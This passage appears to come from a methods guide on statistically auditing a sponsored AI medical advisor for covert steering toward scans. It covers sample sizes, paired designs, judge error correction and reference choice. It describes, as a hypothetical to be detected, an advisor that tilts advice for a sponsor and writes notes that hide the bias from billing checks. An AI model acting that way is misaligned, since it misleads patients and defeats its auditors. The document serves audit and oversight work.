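The required sample grows quickly because halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. The Sichuan hospital takes 600 online bookings a day, so reaching 280,000 patients would take about 15 months. If half the users ignored the advice and had scans at the usual rate, the auditor would need about 560,000 patients per version. If she assigned patients to a version only when they opened the advisor, and all of them followed the advice, she would again need 4,200 users per version.

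She should decide what size of gap she wants to detect before collecting any data. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper bounds, because small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

### Repeated answers and shared cases

The 1,090 cases have to be independent, and an auditor with 100 good ones will be tempted to put each of them to the advisor 11 times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the margin of error. The correction comes from trials in schools and clinics, where people in the same group resemble one another:

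design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The auditor multiplies her sample size by this number, the design effect. Here m is the number of answers per case, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two answers to the same case are no more alike than answers to different cases, and 1 if they are always identical. With 10 answers per case and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so she needs about 6,000 answers, spread over 600 cases. With 50 answers per case, she needs about 27,800 answers and still has to write 556 cases. At that ICC, she needs at least about 545 cases, however many answers she collects for each.

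She can save much more by giving both advisors the same cases. Some messages would make almost any advisor suggest a scan, and pairing the answers removes that variation from the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, replaces the bracket in the sample-size formula with

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two advisors' answers to the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the auditor needs about 550 cases instead of 1,090. In roughly 62 of them only the sponsored advisor would suggest a scan, and in 35 only the reference advisor would. The remaining 450 or so, where both gave the same answer, don't help her tell which advisor suggests more. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15.

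Three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala checked give half the correct number of cases if the user multiplies their output by 1 − ρ, which looks like the natural adjustment. An auditor who did this would test about 270 cases and miss the bias half the time.

A small paired audit can produce too few differing decisions to reach statistical significance, even if they all point the same way. With the Llama model as the reader, only 5 of 143 decisions in Liu's travel audit differed between the sales message and the plain template. All five favoured the agency, but five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so the result could not have reached the 5% level.

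Repeating cases becomes more worthwhile once they are paired. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question, and finds that in paired comparisons the variation between repeated answers is typically larger. Averaging several answers per case therefore removes much of the remaining noise, but it doesn't help with cases that resemble each other. When Kotawala accounted for the similarity of questions on the same subject, the number of adjacent pairs in a top-ten ranking that the benchmark was too small to separate rose from four of nine to six. An auditor who used twenty versions of the same back pain case would have the same problem.

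### Why equal errors can't create a difference

The halved gap in the judge example follows from the equation used earlier for the flagged share of scans. With *p* as an advisor's true rate, collecting the terms in *p* gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p* + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the rate of false flags she would see if an advisor never suggested a scan at all. If the error rates are the same for both advisors, so is this term, and it disappears when she subtracts one rate from the other:

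observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 0.5 for the judge above, 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A negative J would reverse the sign.

If the true difference is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever J is. A bad judge whose errors are equal can therefore make the auditor miss a biased advisor, but it can't make her accuse an honest one more often than chance allows.

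*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows the shrinkage in a real trial of sildenafil (Viagra). A questionnaire classed 48% of men on the drug and 14% of men on placebo as having normal erectile function, a difference of 34 points. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 88%, so J was 0.85 and the corrected difference is about 40 points. The correction changed the ratio between the groups far more, from 3.5 to 18.8, because even a few false flags greatly alter the ratio when the true rate in one group is close to zero. The difference is therefore the more stable figure for an auditor to report.

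Dividing by J corrects the size of the gap but does not recover the lost precision. With 4,200 cases per advisor, an observed gap of 2.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 4.25. The corrected gap is 5 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 8.5, and its statistical significance is unchanged. The error rates are also estimates, which adds uncertainty. In an HIV survey used in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people.

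### An advisor that also writes the notes

Suppose the sponsored advisor drafts the doctor's note as well, and lists more warning signs than the reference advisor does. The billing rule excuses a scan when the record contains a warning sign, so it now misses more of the sponsored advisor's scans. The two advisors have different error rates, and the false-flag terms and multipliers no longer match:

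observed difference = J₁p₁ − J₂p₂ + (specificity₂ − specificity₁)

The table applies this to users who all follow the advice. Throughout, the reference advisor's true rate is 20%, and the rule has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity for that advisor's patients, so the advisor's observed rate is also 20%.

| Advisor under test | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate | Apparent gap (points) |
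|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, ordinary notes | 25% | 60% | 90% | 22.5% | +2.5 |
| Biased, more warning signs | 25% | 50% | 90% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Biased, many more warning signs | 25% | 40% | 90% | 17.5% | −2.5 |
| Honest, thinner notes | 20% | 60% | 87% | 22.4% | +2.4 |

A drop of 10 points in sensitivity hides the bias completely, and a drop of 20 makes the biased advisor look more restrained than its reference. In the last row, an honest advisor whose notes leave out some justifications looks almost the same as a biased one. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. In practice, fuller notes would also keep the rule from wrongly flagging some scans, which would raise specificity and make the biased advisor look even more restrained.

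Notes like these need not be fraudulent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that AI note-taking and coding tools could raise costs if they capture more diagnoses and services than other methods do. The policy brief *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* quotes one vendor's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". At UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, doctors who adopted AI scribes saw 2.8% more patients a week and changed how they billed. The study's lead author says it remains unclear how much of the gain reflects additional services and how much reflects coding, and an auditor would face the same question. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that insurers and providers in one working group agreed that coding had become more intensive, though good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

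The direction of the error depends on which group the instrument measures better. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a sensitivity of 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other. The error in the estimate changed direction when the unvaccinated group, rather than the vaccinated group, had the higher sensitivity.

AI judges have the same problem when they grade one model's answers less accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying one shared correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind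 with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate corrections, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. A method that starts from human grades of each model's own answers, and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated a lead about three times too large.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction for a single rate. Fiedler's result is a strong argument against measuring a judge's errors once and reusing that measurement for every advisor. The auditor should have people check a sample of each advisor's replies, and report J for each advisor along with the difference between them.

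That check would need about 1,770 human-checked replies without a scan from each advisor to have an 80% chance of detecting that specificity is 87% for one and 90% for the other. Having people score all 1,090 original cases would take less work, so human scoring may be the better option for replies whenever she suspects unequal errors. She has no such shortcut for care records, because somebody would have to read the charts, and the advisor may have written those too.

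### False alarms

An auditor usually tests more than one service. If she runs independent tests of 20 services on an honest advisor that matches its reference exactly, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so she tests each service at 0.25%. That brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5% or less, but she needs about 2,080 cases per advisor for each service instead of 1,090. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses less bias. It applies the strictest threshold only to the most significant result, then relaxes it slightly for each later one, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method guarantees only that, on average, no more than 5% of the services she flags will be false alarms. I would be wary of basing an accusation on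 it, but it suits a first screening.

Liu uses a different method because a company could run the travel audit at 36 different settings, with closely related results. The program randomly swaps the labels "sales message" and "template" within each scenario, records the largest gap across the 36 results, and repeats this 1,000 times. With the Qwen reader, the largest real gap was 10.5 points, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced a gap that large. An auditor could do the same with 20 related scans. She also needs a stricter threshold if she checks the results every day and plans to stop as soon as they look significant.

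None of these corrections protects an honest advisor that is more cautious than its reference from a false accusation. The difference between the two is real, so more data makes the accusation more likely. If caution alone raises the rate from 20% to 22%, an auditor with 6,500 cases per advisor will find a significant gap 80% of the time.

Suppose she audits 100 advisors, each against its own reference, with 1,090 error-free cases per advisor. Ten have a sponsor's 5-point tilt, 20 are honest but have become more cautious by the same 5 points, and 70 haven't changed. She flags 8 of the biased advisors, 16 of the cautious ones and about 2 of the unchanged ones, since half of the 5% of chance findings point towards fewer scans and aren't flagged. Only 8 of her 26 flags are right. A stricter significance level could remove the 2 chance findings but would do little about the 16 cautious advisors.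 For those she needs a comparison that caution doesn't affect, such as how often each advisor recommends the sponsor's imaging centre over the county hospital.

Clearing an honest advisor takes more cases than catching a biased one, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small. Even if the true gap were zero, she would need about 12,200 cases per advisor to show that it is smaller than 1.5 points in either direction, the margin Gillani and Baig used.

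### Choosing the reference advisor

Measuring the 5-point gap requires access to the same model without its sponsor. Suppose doctors would suggest a scan in 12% of these grey-zone cases. Tendencies common to all language models add 6 points, this developer's recent caution adds 2, and the sponsor adds 5, for a total of 25%.

| Reference advisor | Its rate | Apparent tilt (points) | What it would miss |
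|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the sponsor | 20% | 5 | Bias already trained into both versions |
| Earlier version | 18% | 7 | A sponsor who was already paying |
| Panel of other models | 18% | 7 | Habits or sponsors the panel has in common |
| Doctors | 12% | 13 | Habits that doctors and models share |

Only a comparison with the same model without the sponsor's influence gives the right answer here, and usually only the developer can supply that model. The auditor also has to know how the influence got in. If it came through the training data, deleting the sponsor's instructions leaves both versions at 25%, so the measured gap is zero.

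Comparing the advisor with an earlier version would count the 2 points caused by the developer's new caution as steering. Comparing it with a panel of other models requires nobody's cooperation, but models differ so much that a 5-point tilt may not stand out. If the rates of ten unsponsored models have a standard deviation of 10 points, an advisor 7 points above their average is well within the normal range. Running more conversations with each model won't change that.

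Models can also share a bias, as the six models in the Sichuan study did on tests. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both direct their models to refer people to health professionals. If a hospital group paid for more referrals, the biased advisor would look fairly normal next to a panel of such models. In Gillani and Baig's study, both the main panel and the four Claude models in the small pilot favoured doctors with female names. Comparing one model with the rest could easily have missed this, but randomly varying the names revealed it, because a neutral model should choose male and female names equally often. For the same reason, the choice between two imaging centres can be tested without a reference advisor.

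Comparing the advisor with doctors can reveal a bias that all the models share, but 8 of the 13 points in the table are unrelated to the sponsor.

Suppose 4 of the doctors' own 12 points come from a habit formed over decades of earning a fee for each scan, and that the models learned this habit from them. Every gap in the table stays the same, because the 4 points are on both sides of each comparison. An auditor could find this shared bias only with evidence that comes from neither the doctors nor the models, such as a trial that randomly assigns grey-zone patients to have a scan or wait and compares how they recover.

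### The methods side by side

All of these methods except reading contracts and instructions compare rates, so errors that affect those rates unequally can mislead them. They differ mainly in which rates they compare and how long that takes.

| Method | Data needed | Speed | What counts as truth | Main source of false positives | Can it show motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and instructions | Internal documents, often under subpoena | Years for Practice Fusion | What the company agreed to do | A payment that never changed the advice | Yes |
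| Claims measures | Bills linked to the advisor's users | Months to years | A billing rule | Sicker patients or thinner notes | No |
| Expert ratings | Detailed cases and a panel | Months to prepare, then minutes | The panel's median rating | Panel error and honest caution | No |
| Event studies | Answers or bills from before and after a payment began | Months, with earlier data | The trend in a control service | Another change at the same time | Partly, if the timing fits |
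| Test patients | Access to the advisor and a reference | Days | A known need or the reference's answer | An honest difference between models | Partly, if only the sponsor's profit varies |
| Randomised access | A hospital's cooperation and its records | Weeks to more than a year | Care of patients given the other version or none | Unequal record-keeping | Partly, if only the sponsor differs |
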